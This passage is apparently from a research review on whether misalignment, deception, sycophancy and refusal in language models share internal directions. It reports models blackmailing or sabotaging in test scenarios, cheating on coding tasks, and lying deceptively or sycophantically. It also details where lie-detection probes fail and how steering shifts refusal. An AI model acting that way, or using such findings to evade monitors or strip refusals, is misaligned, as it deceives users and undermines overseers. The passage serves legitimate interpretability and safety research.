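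The rate from the eight questions is a much poorer guide to which behaviours have changed, and it left 40.5% of the variance in the behaviour profiles unexplained. Among 1,317 pairs of fine-tuned models with identical rates, 68% differed by more than 0.20 on at least one behaviour. The largest difference was in deception in 63% of those cases and in discrimination in 21%.

The published medians make it unlikely that these pairs simply differ in their overall amount of misalignment, with eight questions being too few to detect the difference. Two models with identical rates typically differed by 0.041 in their average shift, but by 0.28 on the behaviour where they were furthest apart. If two models matched on seven behaviours and differed by 0.28 on the eighth, their averages would differ by 0.28/8, or 0.035. A typical pair therefore looks more like two models that differ on one or two behaviours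 than two that differ slightly on all of them.

The models trained on insecure code had an average misalignment rate of 0.00 on the eight questions, although their discrimination score rose by 0.18. The models trained on wrong maths answers also had a rate of 0.00, but their deception score rose by 0.31. The eight questions alone would therefore have shown no harm from either dataset.

The profiles were more alike among the most misaligned models, and those of five fine-tuned models with rates between 0.45 and 0.48 largely overlapped. This could mean severe misalignment takes one form, but Domingues and colleagues point out that models near the top of the scale also have less room to differ. They trained each combination of model and dataset only once, so some differences between profiles may be due to the random seed.

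### One large component

Domingues and colleagues calculated the correlations between the eight behaviours across the 104 fine-tuned models, then used principal component analysis to find out how many independent patterns the behaviours contain. The first component accounted for 77.5% of the variance, and all eight behaviours contributed to it in the same direction. The second, mostly deception, accounted for 9.8%, and the third, mostly help with weapons, accounted for 4.1%.

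They summarise this as an effective dimension, the participation ratio that Costa and Vicente used for characters, applied here to behaviours. It would be 8 for eight unrelated behaviours of equal variance and 1 if all eight always moved together. The measured value was 1.63. Shuffling the behaviour labels, which destroys any real correlation, raised it to 7.38.

The participation ratio gives an effective dimension of 1.63, but this is almost no evidence of how many smaller patterns there are, so it cannot show that there is only slightly more than one disposition. Because the first component has 77.5% of the variance, the effective dimension must be between 1.54, if a single second component has all the rest, and 1.65, if seven others share it equally.

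### Differences between models

The first component may also reflect how easily each model changes. Before calculating the correlations, Domingues and colleagues subtracted each dataset's average profile to remove differences between datasets. They did not subtract each model's average, although the average shift was 0.565 for Ministral-3-14B and 0.001 for Qwen3.8-27B. The order of the models was also similar whichever dataset they were trained on, with an average rank correlation of 0.80 between datasets.

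Deception and abuse could be strongly correlated across models even if they depended on two unrelated directions. This would happen if fine-tuning moved Ministral a long way along both directions and Qwen along neither. Projecting out the deception direction would still leave the abuse unchanged. Fine-tuning may have had a similarly uneven effect in practice. Domingues and colleagues suggest that their training method had little effect on Qwen3.8-27B because its unusual architecture let them adapt the attention projections in only 16 of its 64 layers.

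Averaging each model's published results over the thirteen datasets leaves only the differences between models, and one component then accounts for about 87% of the variance. Models that change easily on one behaviour tend to change easily on the others. Some models might adopt a harmful persona more readily, or the same training might change their weights more effectively, and either explanation would produce the same correlations.

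A better test would subtract the model averages as well as the dataset averages. It would show whether a dataset that makes a particular model unusually deceptive also makes that model unusually abusive. If the first component stayed large, differences in susceptibility between models could no longer explain it.

The judges agreed least with the human rater on deception and help with weapons, which weakens the evidence that these behaviours are partly separate. Each fine-tuned model gave thousands of answers, so random scoring errors should mostly cancel out, but the judges could be consistently wrong about what counts as deception. The human check is also rough, because one person rated only about 22 answers per behaviour. Help with weapons also increased so little that there was little variation to correlate with other behaviours.

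### Whether good behaviour generalises as a unit

If harmful behaviours share a cause, training against one might reduce the others. Anthropic tested this on Claude Sonnet 4, using fictional scenarios in which the model could blackmail someone, sabotage research or frame someone for a crime. The model took the harmful option in 22% of runs (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, *Teaching Claude Why*, 2026).

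The first approach was to train the model on similar scenarios in which the assistant behaved well. About 30 million tokens of ordinary good responses reduced the rate of misbehaviour only to 15%. Responses that included explicit ethical reasoning reduced it to 3%, and to about 1% with 85 million tokens. But training on such scenarios did not reduce misbehaviour in a separate automated audit that covered a wider range of situations.

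Kutasov and colleagues then tried conversations in which the user, not the AI, faced an ethical dilemma and asked for advice. Three million tokens of this data reduced the rate as much as the 85 million tokens of scenarios had, and the model also did better in the wider audit. The result depended on the quality of the advice. Without a final step in which Claude rewrote each response to fit Anthropic's written principles for the model, the rate was 19%.

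In these two experiments, the datasets had much the same effect on behaviour in the scenarios but different effects elsewhere. This is hard to reconcile with a single disposition behind all the misbehaviour, because lowering that disposition enough to prevent blackmail should have reduced other misbehaviour too, whichever dataset was used. The model can evidently learn to avoid blackmail either as part of a broader change in behaviour or as a narrow habit.

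Lindsey (2026), from the same company, is less optimistic in *Interpretability team priorities update*, writing that alignment training often generalises poorly and that attempts to shape Claude's character often change its behaviour only in narrow contexts. This view is compatible with the advice result, because Kutasov and colleagues were looking for the data that generalised best and found that several other kinds did worse. They also do not claim that their methods would stop a model from learning to cheat in training environments that reward cheating.

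OpenAI has tested the same idea with reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for good answers instead of giving it answers to copy. In *Reinforcement Learning Towards Broadly and Persistently Beneficial Models*, Jagadeesh, Arora and colleagues (2026) replaced 5% of a standard training mix with conversations that rewarded traits such as honesty, fairness and openness to correction. They compared the resulting model with one trained on the standard mix using the same amount of computation. The model trained on the modified mix did better on 44 of 53 other evaluations of alignment and benefit, by 9.1 percentage points on average. Thirty of the improvements and three declines were statistically significant.

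In a narrower version of the experiment, the added conversations were all about health. The model still improved on 17 of 19 evaluations, including ones unrelated to health. On coding tasks that are impossible to complete honestly, its score for not cheating rose from 0.136 to 0.400. Its score on a general misalignment test rose from 0.840 to 0.877, an increase that could be due to chance.

Jagadeesh and colleagues checked two simpler explanations. When they used the full set of conversations but rewarded general helpfulness, none of ten representative evaluations improved significantly, whereas seven did when they rewarded the beneficial traits. The conversations alone did not produce the effect. Refusals on the alignment evaluations also rose from 13.2% to 23.9%, which could raise safety scores without any change in the answers. But when the researchers compared only cases where neither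 model refused, the trained model still did better on 19 of 20 evaluations.

A general gain in competence is harder to rule out as an explanation. The trained model also improved by 4.7 points on graduate-level science questions and by 7.1 points on a software engineering test. Some of the alignment evaluations, such as those for factual accuracy, partly measure ability.

### Narrow harm without broad harm

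Jagadeesh and colleagues also fine-tuned two models to give bad medical advice: one that had been through the beneficial training and one that had not yet had any reinforcement learning.

| Evaluation | Fall in score without beneficial training | Fall in score with it |
|---|---|---|
| Health questions (HealthBench) | 0.35 | 0.31 |
| General misalignment | 0.36 | 0.08 |
| Alignment questions | 0.46 | 0.07 |
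| Compliance with OpenAI's rules for models | 0.27 | 0.16 |

Both models learned to give worse health answers, but only one became much worse at everything else. A model can therefore learn to give bad medical advice without becoming broadly misaligned, even though the first often leads to the second. The comparison does not establish that the beneficial traits protected the other model, because any large amount of reinforcement learning might have done the same.

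Earlier training can also determine which behaviours a model learns together. In *Model Spec Midtraining*, Li, Wichers and colleagues (2026) gave models documents discussing the principles they were meant to follow, then trained them on examples of good behaviour. Models given documents about different principles could end up with different values even after training on the same examples. The links between behaviours therefore depend partly on training, and a pattern found in one set of models may not hold in another.

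Harmful behaviours are much less correlated across released models than across the models in EMERGE. When Jagadeesh and colleagues compared OpenAI models from o3 to GPT-5.5 on a large set of alignment evaluations, the average rank correlation between evaluations was only 0.107. The first component accounted for 28.2% of the variance, compared with 15% to 21% in shuffled data, so there is some common pattern, but it is small. One likely reason is that the models in EMERGE had all undergone the same kind of harmful training, which affected some more than others, while released models differ in many ways at once. The evaluations also vary in format and grading, which weakens correlations.

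### From behaviour to representation

Correlated behaviour is good evidence of a common cause, but that cause could be something other than a shared direction, such as how much training changed the weights, a general loss of ability or a bias in the judge. Domingues and colleagues found only weak correlations between loss of ability and the four behaviours they checked, the strongest being −0.27 for hallucination. Lost ability is therefore unlikely to be the main cause, but this result doesn't show whether the behaviours share one direction or have several that training strengthens together.

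Weak correlation does not rule out a shared direction either. Suppose one internal quantity drives both deception and help with weapons, but deception begins when it reaches 1 and help with weapons when it reaches 3. Fine-tuning that raises it to 2 will produce a deceptive model that still refuses to help with weapons, while raising it to 4 will produce both behaviours. The profiles would therefore differ more among mildly misaligned models than among severely misaligned ones, much as they do in EMERGE.

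On this account, if one dataset raises the shared quantity in a model more than another does, it should also raise every harmful behaviour at least as much. Researchers could check this with EMERGE's data. If one dataset reliably caused more deception and the other more discrimination in the same model, a single quantity could not explain both results.

In a research agenda for Resolution, *Thousand-dimensional structure* (2026), David Africa and Geoffrey Irving reject the idea of a single dimension from good to evil. They hope that about a thousand dimensions could describe how a model's behaviours are linked, far fewer than its trillions of parameters. The figure is a guess, and EMERGE cannot test it because measurements of eight behaviours can reveal at most eight dimensions.

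## Deception and sycophancy

Deception and sycophancy each include several behaviours, though research on harmful dispositions usually treats each as one. A model can deceive a user by inventing a fact, leaving one out or denying that it knows something. It can be sycophantic by accepting a user's false claim or by praising the user's question. Domingues and colleagues found that a single misalignment rate most often missed differences in deception. A single deception score could likewise miss differences between kinds of deception. A developer who wants to monitor for deception therefore needs to know whether one probe can detect all its forms.

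### Truth probes and lying

Lying means stating something one believes to be false, so research on deception often starts with how a model represents truth. Ying and colleagues trained a separate probe on each of five kinds of true and false statements: definitions (a triangle has three sides), empirical facts (Paris is the capital of France), logic (if a = b and b = c, then a = c), fiction (Peter Pan can fly) and ethics (whether a described action is wrong). Each probe also detected falsehoods in the other four kinds. Ying and colleagues then tested the probes on two kinds of lying.

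In the test of sycophantic lying, Llama-3.3-70B first answered multiple-choice science questions, and its answers were taken as its beliefs. It then answered the same questions for a user who claimed to be an expert and preferred a particular answer. Switching to the user's answer counted as a lie, and the model did this 8.5% of the time. In the honest control, the user preferred the model's original answer. The model agreed with the user in both the lies and the controls, so a probe could not tell them apart by detecting agreement.

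For expectation-inverted lying, Ying and colleagues combined true and false statements with an instruction to pretend to be a dishonest person. The user then expects false statements, so they counted the true ones as lies.

The probes had an AUROC of about 0.55 on both kinds of lying, barely above the 0.5 expected from guessing. An AUROC well below 0.5 means the probe detects something relevant but tends to rank the examples in the wrong order.

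On the expectation-inverted data, a probe that detected only literal truth would have an AUROC close to 0, because the labels are reversed, while one that detected whether the model was defying the user's expectations would score close to 1. The actual score was 0.55, so the probes may respond to a mixture of the two, or the instruction to be dishonest may disturb what they detect. A probe trained on the expectation-inverted data scored about 0.28 on the ordinary statements, so it partly tracked literal truth, with the sign reversed.

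The probe trained on all the domains together detected both kinds of lying, but Ying and colleagues warn that it might miss a kind absent from its training data.

### Removing truth directions in two stages

To separate general directions from those that matter for only one kind of falsehood, Ying and colleagues repeatedly trained a probe and projected its direction out of the activations:

1. They trained a probe on all domains together, projected its direction out, and trained another on what remained. Each round produced a new general direction, perpendicular to the earlier ones.
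2. They projected out these general directions, along with others common to smaller groups of domains. They then repeated the process on one domain at a time to find its specific directions.

The first general direction's accuracy ranged from 85% on logic to 100% on a scenario about insider trading, and the next four also worked across domains. Most of the specific directions were accurate in their own domain and close to chance elsewhere.

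A jointly trained probe can be a mixture of separate detectors. Finding five general directions in a row counts against the simplest mixture, in which each domain has only one direction of its own. Suppose lying shifts activations by (3, 0) in one domain and by (0, 3) in another. A probe with weights (1, 1) detects both. Projecting out that probe's direction leaves (1.5, −1.5) and (−1.5, 1.5), which are opposites, so no second probe can give both a positive score. In that case, the search should have stopped after one general direction. However, the second stage found four specific directions per domain, and probes could combine these in several ways. The procedure therefore can't show whether the general directions are more than mixtures.

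Ying and colleagues also used LEACE, a method that removes everything a linear probe could use to separate true from false statements in one domain. Accuracy fell to chance only for the chosen kind of truth, so the five kinds do not all have the same axis. New probes trained on the other kinds still worked almost perfectly on their own data, but they now transferred to only some kinds. In a model that Ying and colleagues fitted to these results, directions common to three to six domains accounted for most of the structure.

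The near-perfect scores after removal can overstate how separate the kinds of truth are. When true and false statements are very easy to tell apart, a probe can score well using even a small remaining difference. The scores therefore show that the axes are not identical, but don't measure how far apart they are.

### Steering and post-training

Ying and colleagues tested whether a direction that detects falsehood in every domain also controls it in every domain. They steered an 8-billion-parameter Llama model on 1,024 factual questions and measured the log-probability of the correct answer minus that of a wrong answer of the same type, such as another person's name. Steering along the domain-specific directions increased this difference by 0.05 on average, while steering along the general direction reduced it by 0.07.

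These numbers mean that the odds of the correct answer over the wrong one rose by about 5% or fell by about 7%. Steering mostly strengthened correct answers that the model already favoured and rarely turned wrong answers into right ones. The test also suited the specific directions, because many came from factual datasets, although the direction specific to sycophantic lying hurt performance even more than the general one. The experiment is therefore better evidence about which directions help with factual questions than about whether any single direction controls honesty.

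Post-training, which turns a base model into a chat assistant, seems to make models represent sycophantic lying less like other falsehoods. Probes trained on ordinary true and false statements had an AUROC of 0.74 on sycophantic lying in the base versions of the 70-billion- and 8-billion-parameter Llama models, but 0.62 and 0.59 in the chat versions. Qwen models showed the same change, but only when Ying and colleagues put a stronger penalty on large probe weights.

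Ying and colleagues suggest that this change may explain why chat models are more sycophantic than base models, but they did not test whether reversing it would make a model less sycophantic. Even a score of 0.74 is far below the 0.95 or more that a probe trained on sycophantic lying reached, so post-training widened an existing gap.

### Types of deception

Evasion and concealment can deceive without any false statement. To cover more of these cases, Natarajan, Jain and colleagues (2026), in *One Probe Won't Catch Them All*, took 16 types of deception from a 1991 taxonomy, including bluffing, forgery and white lies. They trained a probe for each type on Google's Gemma 2 9B. In each training pair, the same factual statement followed two instructions, one honest and one deceptive in a particular way. They left out the last five tokens of the statement so that the probe would learn from the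 instruction rather than from whether the statement was true. They also wrote 34 pairs of instructions that changed the framing, for example by giving the model a role or an identity, without naming a type of deception.

The instruction explained 70.6% of the variation in performance across 2,000 probes, compared with 2.7% for the layer and 2.5% for the choice of facts. Natarajan and colleagues then tested the probes on ten datasets in which the model had written its own honest and deceptive answers.

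| Probe | Average AUROC |
|---|---|
| Generic honest and deceptive instructions | 0.689 |
| Best single probe, chosen on separate validation data | 0.721 |
| Best type-specific probe for each dataset, chosen with hindsight | 0.797 |

Using a single better probe for every dataset gained 0.032, while using the best probe for each dataset gained 0.108. The larger gain is partly luck, because each dataset's probe was picked from 16 in hindsight. To check this, Natarajan and colleagues split each dataset in half. The same probe was best on both halves 45% of the time, compared with about 6% by chance. The differences between probes are therefore real, but choosing a probe in advance would probably gain less than 0.108.

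In practice, a developer would have to choose the probe from a description of the deception. To test how well this works, Natarajan and colleagues generated a dataset for each of the 16 types. The matching probe ranked among the top three for 8 types, compared with about 3 types if the rankings were random, and it beat the generic probe for 12 types. Choosing a probe by deception type helps, but it often doesn't identify the best one.

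The 16 types also overlap considerably. When Natarajan and colleagues grouped the probes by how similarly they scored the same answers, the deception probes formed four clusters. One cluster contained evasion, exaggeration, false alarms, forgery, tricks and white lies, with an average correlation of 0.85. Probes for harmless behaviours such as joking and role-play formed a fifth cluster. This suggests that models represent deception along a handful of directions rather than one or 16.

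In *Beyond Liars' Bench*, Moustafa, Feser and Mai (2026) trained probes on three broader categories of deception (fabrication, exaggeration and omission) and tested them on four other kinds, such as claiming to be human or hiding a user's gender. No category was consistently the best training data. At the earlier of the two layers they examined, exaggeration was best for one test, fabrication for another and omission for a third. On the fourth test, a probe trained on none of the three categories did best.

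Training on a mixture of all three categories never produced the best probe, which seems to conflict with Ying and colleagues' success with joint training. But Ying and colleagues tested their joint probe on new examples from the domains it was trained on, while Moustafa and colleagues tested theirs on kinds of deception absent from its training data. Averaging over many domains should help isolate a common component, but three categories from a single dataset may be too few.

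In one test, Moustafa and colleagues asked models whether they knew how to carry out a dangerous task, and counted a false denial as a lie. The standard linear probe had an AUROC of 0.13 or 0.14, depending on the layer, so reversing its predictions would have made it a fairly good detector. The researchers suggest that the probe did badly because such denials are mixed up with refusal and other safety behaviour, and because the training and test data differed greatly.

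### Instructed and spontaneous lies

Many deception probes are trained on models that were told to lie, but developers worry about models that lie without being told to. *Asymmetries in Spontaneous and Instructed Deception* (Luikham, 2026) compared these two kinds of deception in Llama-3.1-70B. The instructed prompts told the model to be honest or to deceive. The spontaneous prompts only gave it a reason to deceive, and an AI judge decided whether it had deceived.

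At the layer where the probes worked best, the directions for instructed and spontaneous deception had a cosine similarity of 0.52 for fabrication and 0.44 for omission, compared with 0.011 by chance. Under the shared-part model, about half of each direction's squared length is common to both settings. Probes trained on spontaneous deception classified instructed deception with 98% accuracy, averaged over lies and honest answers. Probes trained on instructed deception classified spontaneous deception with at most 89% accuracy.

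Probes trained on instructed examples did much worse when they also had to classify the type of lie. They correctly classified nearly all honest answers but only 16% of spontaneous fabrications and 39% of spontaneous omissions. A probe can therefore transfer well for deception as a whole while failing to identify the type.

Luikham also extracted directions from the last token of the prompt, before the model began to answer. These directions worked best for steering, even though the instructed and spontaneous ones were almost perpendicular, with cosines of 0.05 for fabrication and 0.01 for omission. On the spontaneous prompts, steering with the instructed direction raised the average fabrication score from 6 out of 100 to 85, and steering with the spontaneous direction raised it to 46. Two almost perpendicular directions could therefore produce the same behaviour.

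Disturbing the model in any direction may produce some of these effects. Steering against the instructed direction turned 97% of spontaneous fabrications into honest answers, but steering in random directions did the same for 35%. Luikham also had few spontaneous fabrications to study and tested only one model.

### Agreement and praise

Sycophancy seems to divide more clearly than deception. In *Sycophancy Is Not One Thing*, Vennemeyer, Duong and colleagues (2025) distinguish three behaviours: accepting a user's false claim (sycophantic agreement), accepting a true one (genuine agreement), and complimenting the user (praise). For example, a model that accepts a user's claim that 18 − 12 = 5 is agreeing sycophantically, provided it gives the right answer when nobody suggests a wrong one. If it also calls the user brilliant, the answer counts as praise too.

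The researchers built examples from simple arithmetic and eight sets of facts, varying separately whether the user was right and whether the answer contained praise. This separates the behaviours better than comparing datasets with different formats would. They computed a mean-difference direction for each behaviour, using all the other examples as the contrast.

In early layers of a 30-billion-parameter Qwen model, the directions for sycophantic and genuine agreement were almost identical, with a cosine of 0.99. The cosine fell to 0.07 by layer 25, then rose somewhat in the last layers. The praise direction had a cosine below 0.2 with both agreement directions at every layer.

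Steering could also change each behaviour largely independently of the other two. The table gives the average change in the target behaviour across layers, in percentage points, followed by the largest change in either of the others.

| Model | Steering sycophantic agreement | Steering genuine agreement | Steering praise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-30B | 16.6 / 1.0 | 8.7 / 0.4 | 9.3 / 0.4 |
| Qwen3-4B | 10.4 / 1.5 | 4.1 / 0.2 | 3.9 / 0.0 |
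| Llama-3.1-8B | 7.1 / 0.6 | 7.6 / 2.2 | 38.8 / 7.9 |

The selectivity was weaker in a harder test on common misconceptions. Steering sycophantic agreement in Qwen3-30B changed that behaviour 4.5 times as much as the next most affected one, and the ratio for genuine agreement was 2.9. Vennemeyer and colleagues could still steer the third behaviour after projecting out the directions for the other two.

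These results don't require a special direction for sycophantic agreement. Suppose the model represents only whether it is agreeing, with strength a, and whether what it is writing is false, with strength f. The four possible answers are then:

- sycophantic agreement: (a, f)
- genuine agreement: (a, −f)
- correct disagreement: (−a, −f)
- incorrect disagreement: (−a, f)

If all four are equally common, subtracting the average of the other three gives a direction proportional to (a, f) for sycophantic agreement and (a, −f) for genuine agreement. Their cosine is

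cos = (a² − f²) / (a² + f²)

In early layers, where the model has not yet computed whether the claim is false, f is near zero and the cosine is near 1. The cosine falls to zero as f grows to match a. The measured cosine of 0.07 corresponds to an f of about 0.93a.

The same two quantities would explain the selective steering. Adding (a, f) pushes the model towards agreeing and saying something false. Both effects push the model to accept a user's false claim, but they oppose each other when the claim is true, so genuine agreement barely changes. On this reading, sycophantic agreement combines agreement and falsehood, which connects it to the truth directions that Ying and colleagues studied.

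The evidence that agreement and praise are represented separately is stronger, because their directions are nearly perpendicular and each behaviour can be changed with little effect on the other. However, Vennemeyer and colleagues inserted the praise into their training examples and did not separate sincere praise from flattery. Their praise direction may therefore control compliments in general, so reducing it would not necessarily make a model more honest about a user's work.

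At least one search for a sycophancy direction has failed. *No Usable Linear "Capitulation Direction" in Two Small LLMs* (2026) reports that neither of its two models had a direction that could reliably control whether the model gave in when a user pushed back.

### A sycophancy direction that carries agreement

Researchers often extract a "sycophancy" direction by comparing answers that agree with the user to answers that disagree. Steering with such a direction could reduce all agreement, including agreement with true statements. In *Dual-Stance Evaluation of Sycophancy*, Buchan (2026) tested this on an 8-billion-parameter Llama model by presenting both sides of each topic. For example, one user said that the Earth was flat and another said that it was round, or one user preferred cats and another preferred dogs.

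Asking about both sides of a question helps to identify sycophancy. The model agreed 90% of the time that books are better than films, but this reflected a consistent preference rather than sycophancy, because it usually disagreed with a user who preferred films. On seven other topics, such as tea or coffee, it agreed with both sides.

Steering away from agreement reduced agreement on these seven topics by 89%, but reduced agreement with well-established facts by only 14%. Agreement started at about the same level in both groups (93% and 96%), so Buchan concludes that the direction does not push every answer equally towards disagreement.

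Steering could still have pushed equally on every statement despite the similar starting rates, because rates near 100% can hide large differences in log-odds. If steering lowered the log-odds of agreement by 5 for every statement, one with 95% agreement would fall to 11%, while one with 99.9% agreement would fall only to 87%. Buchan sampled 20 answers per statement, too few to distinguish 95% from 99.9% reliably. The model may have started with higher odds of agreeing that the Earth is round than that tea is better than coffee.

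Buchan also found that the activations for sycophantic and factual agreement occupied different subspaces, although the steering direction overlapped about equally with both. The sycophantic answers were mostly about tastes, while the factual answers were about science and history. The subspaces may therefore differ because the topics did, which weakens the evidence that the model distinguishes two kinds of agreement.

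The sycophancy depended heavily on the prompt. The original prompt described the model as a friend having a casual conversation. When Buchan used a neutral prompt instead, agreement on the seven topics fell from 93% to 5% without any steering. Steering at the same strength lowered factual agreement from 100% to 70% under the neutral prompt but by only 3% under the casual one, so a developer who checked for side effects only in casual conversations would have missed most of them.

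### Could the datasets create the separation?

Two dispositions can appear separate because their datasets differ in some other way. In Ying and colleagues' data, the sycophantic lies are multiple-choice answers to difficult science questions that follow a long description of the user, while the ordinary falsehoods are short statements about familiar facts. A truth probe might fail on the sycophantic lies because of the format or the difficulty. A direct test would keep the multiple-choice format but remove the user's opinion, and if the probe still failed, sycophancy could not be the reason.

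*LLMs Know They're Wrong and Agree Anyway* (2026) argues that sycophancy and lying share a mechanism. It attributes the weak transfer to probes that also fit variation specific to each task. When the templates for sycophancy and lying were identical, the two shared between 40% and 87% of their most important attention heads across twelve models. "Lying" here means the difference between true and false factual statements, so the overlap fits the idea that sycophantic agreement combines agreement with falsehood. But one head can write different vectors for different inputs, so shared heads do not establish a shared direction.

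Compliance is another possible confounder. In most training data, the honest answer is also the one the user asked for, so a probe can learn to detect obedience instead of honesty. *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors* (2026) describes a probe whose training included instructions that conflicted with the truth. Its AUROC was 0.98 on a model playing a character who gets facts wrong, and never fell below 0.90 across three models, whereas every earlier probe fell below 0.90 at some point. Since a linear probe trained on better data works, at least some failures on role-play come from the training data.

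Whether probes find one truth direction or several also depends on the layer. Poulis, Crovella and Terzi (2026), in *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs*, trained probes on statements such as "The city of Paris is in France" and tested them on sentences containing "not". In layers 4 to 10 of an 8-billion-parameter Llama model, the AUROC was close to 0, which means the probes treated true negated sentences as false. In the middle layers, the same kind of probe worked well on both types of sentence. A researcher who examined only an early layer would conclude that affirmative and negated sentences have opposite truth directions.

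Probes trained on simpler facts transferred much less well to statements that took several steps to check, such as how many of five cities are in Germany, and using a better layer did not fix this. Poulis and colleagues kept the subject matter the same, so difficulty alone can make one kind of truth look like two. Difficulty may also have affected the sycophancy results, because the science questions were much harder than the ordinary statements.

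Simple wording patterns can also reverse a probe. *How High Is 0.6?* (2026) compares published truth probes with classifiers that use only the words in a statement. One such classifier, trained on statements that one number is larger than another, got every statement wrong when "larger" became "smaller". On the same test, the published probe for a 13-billion-parameter Llama model was 7% accurate, and the probe for the 70-billion-parameter version was 55% accurate. The smaller model's probe may therefore have failed because of the wording, rather than because the model represents truth differently in the two sets of statements.

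Shared wording can also make different kinds of deception appear to share one direction. In *Rift* (2026), a probe trained on lies about geography perfectly detected lies about science and history in a small Qwen model. But the test used only 12 facts per subject, and the probe may have learned a surface pattern common to all the lies. Wording does not explain every successful transfer. For one pair of datasets in *How High Is 0.6?*, the word-based classifier performed at chance, while the activation probes were at least 96% accurate.

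Persona prompts raise the same difficulty for claims about kinds of sycophancy. Jain, Yost and Abdullah (2026), in *Gotta Catch them all*, instructed a Gemma 2 model to seek harmony, seek approval or avoid conflict. From layer 14 onward, probes could identify the three modes perfectly, even though the answers were hard to tell apart. This is unsurprising, because the activations could retain the differences between the instructions. When Jain and colleagues removed the instructions and used different social situations to induce the modes, the probes were still 96.7% accurate. But the situations also differed in content, so the probes could have learned to recognise the situations rather than the modes. The three modes also shared a dominant direction, and removing the directions specific to each mode changed the model's output very little.

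*Dissociating the Internal Representations of Sycophancy in LLMs* (Baez, Karny and Pataranutaporn, 2026) studies factual sycophancy, where a model gives up a correct answer, and opinion sycophancy, where it gives up a neutral position. The researchers generated 3,000 conversations of each kind and gave them to a Gemma model and a Llama model. In every conversation, the user objected to the model's first answer with one of the same ten phrases. Using the same prompts on both models helps to rule out the dataset as the only cause of any difference between their results.

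| Model | Factual probe tested on opinions | Opinion probe tested on facts | Cosine between the two directions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-3-12B | 0.91 | 0.87 | 0.84 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.61 | 0.70 | −0.11 |

Every probe had an AUROC above 0.9 on the kind of sycophancy it was trained to detect. The two kinds were nearly unified in Gemma but largely separate in Llama. If the conversations alone had caused the separation, Gemma should have shown it too. The number of sycophancy directions may vary between models.

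The comparison is not perfectly controlled, because the activations came from final answers that each model wrote itself. Steering factual sycophancy in Llama also had weaker and less regular effects, which Baez and colleagues attribute to possible quirks in that dataset. Still, steering the two kinds separately reduced sycophancy more. With a single combined direction, the lowest rates they could reach in Llama without spoiling too many answers were 11% for factual and 14% for opinion sycophancy. With two independently adjustable directions, the rates fell to 9% and 7%.

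## Refusal: many directions that act as one control

Refusal protects against harm, but researchers have debated whether it is one direction or many for longer than they have for any harmful disposition. In 2024, Arditi and colleagues reported that in each chat model they studied, a single direction controlled whether the model refused harmful requests. Models also refuse for other reasons, such as missing information or a task beyond their abilities. Joad and colleagues tested whether these refusals have the same direction as safety refusals.

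### Eleven sets of refused requests

Joad and colleagues took eleven sets of prompts from four benchmarks. Six cover safety or content policy topics, such as hate speech, help with crimes and unqualified professional advice. Two contain requests that treat the model as human or ask for something it cannot do, and two contain incomplete or unanswerable requests. The last set comes from XSTest, a benchmark that pairs unsafe prompts with harmless ones that resemble them. Each set's mean-difference direction points from harmless prompts to prompts the model should decline.

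In Google's Gemma 2 9B, the cosine similarities between refusal directions ranged from −0.06 to 0.92. Joad and colleagues grouped the directions by similarity and found two clusters that broadly correspond to the reason for refusing.

| Pairs of directions | Number of pairs | Average cosine |
|---|---|---|
| Both about safety or policy (including XSTest) | 21 | 0.71 |
| Both about ability or missing information | 6 | 0.64 |
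| One from each cluster | 28 | 0.42 |

Sampling noise cannot explain these differences, because directions from different samples of the same category had average cosines of at least 0.97. (Some samples overlapped, which makes that figure slightly too high.)

A cosine of 0.42 is weak evidence that the two clusters share anything related to refusal. Ten of the eleven directions start from the same pool of harmless prompts, which alone can produce a cosine near 0.5. If the average activations for two categories are as far from each other as each is from the harmless average, the three points form an equilateral triangle. The two directions are the sides that meet at the harmless average, so the angle between them is 60 degrees and their cosine is 0.5.

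In *A Unified Mechanistic Analysis of Knowledge- and Safety-Based Refusals*, Son, Kim and colleagues (2026) avoided this problem by giving each kind of refusal its own harmless prompts. They wrote 213 groups of four prompts, each group sharing a topic and format. In each group, the model should refuse one prompt because it cannot know the answer, such as a fictional person's phone number, and another because answering would be unsafe, such as a real person's private number. The other two prompts are answerable versions of these.

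The cosine between the two refusal directions was 0.70 to 0.79 in three models and their fine-tuned versions. This is much better evidence that the directions have a large part in common, although each value comes from the layer where the model's cosine was highest. Son and colleagues also kept only the groups in which every model refused and answered as intended, so borderline cases are missing.

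The parts specific to each kind of refusal separated mainly in the last layers. In those layers, the shared direction favoured words such as "sorry" and "regret", while the difference between the two directions separated words about availability from words about law and privacy. Son and colleagues conclude that a model first commits to refusing and then specifies its grounds, but their probes suggest that it distinguishes the grounds earlier. A probe trained on safety refusals was 81% to 86% accurate on knowledge refusals, while one trained on knowledge refusals was only 58% to 63% accurate on safety refusals. The gap already existed in early layers, so the late separation may reflect the wording of a refusal more than the reason for it.

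### Refusing and recognising harm

The usual refusal direction runs from harmless to harmful prompts, so it could represent the harm in the request as well as the decision to refuse. To check this, Joad and colleagues computed a direction from harmless prompts alone, comparing those the model wrongly refused with those it answered. The cosine similarity between the two directions was only about 0.10, although both were fairly stable across samples. If the usual direction represented only refusal, the two should have been close.

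*Refusal Reads Only a Slice of What the Model Knows* (2026) reports a similar separation in OpenAI's open-weight GPT-OSS. The direction that represents whether a request is harmful had a cosine similarity of 0.16 with the direction for refusing it.

Mistaken refusals may also vary more than justified ones. *Over-Refusal and Representation Subspaces* (Maskey, Dras and Naseem, 2026) examines cases where an 8-billion-parameter Llama model refused a harmless task because of the text it contained, such as translating a sentence about making a poisonous gas. The average direction for these refusals had a cosine similarity of 0.41 with the direction for refusing harmful requests, and it changed with the task. Maskey and colleagues conclude that justified refusals have one direction whatever the task. They have less evidence for this, because the mistaken refusals came from four tasks, while the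 justified ones came only from requests to rephrase harmful text and from direct harmful instructions.

The refusal direction can also depend on the language of the request. *Is Refusal Direction Universal across Low-Resourced Languages?* (2026) reports that the Belarusian refusal direction was close to the English one, while the Bashkir direction was nearly perpendicular to the English one (cosine −0.01). However, the Bashkir refusal signal was strongest in layers later than the one used for the comparison, so the low cosine may partly mean that the signal had not yet fully formed.

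### What steering changes

Joad and colleagues steered three models along each direction and tested them on 200 prompts, half harmful and half harmless. Before steering, the models refused half of each kind. Strong steering along any of the eleven directions made Gemma refuse at least 92% of both kinds.

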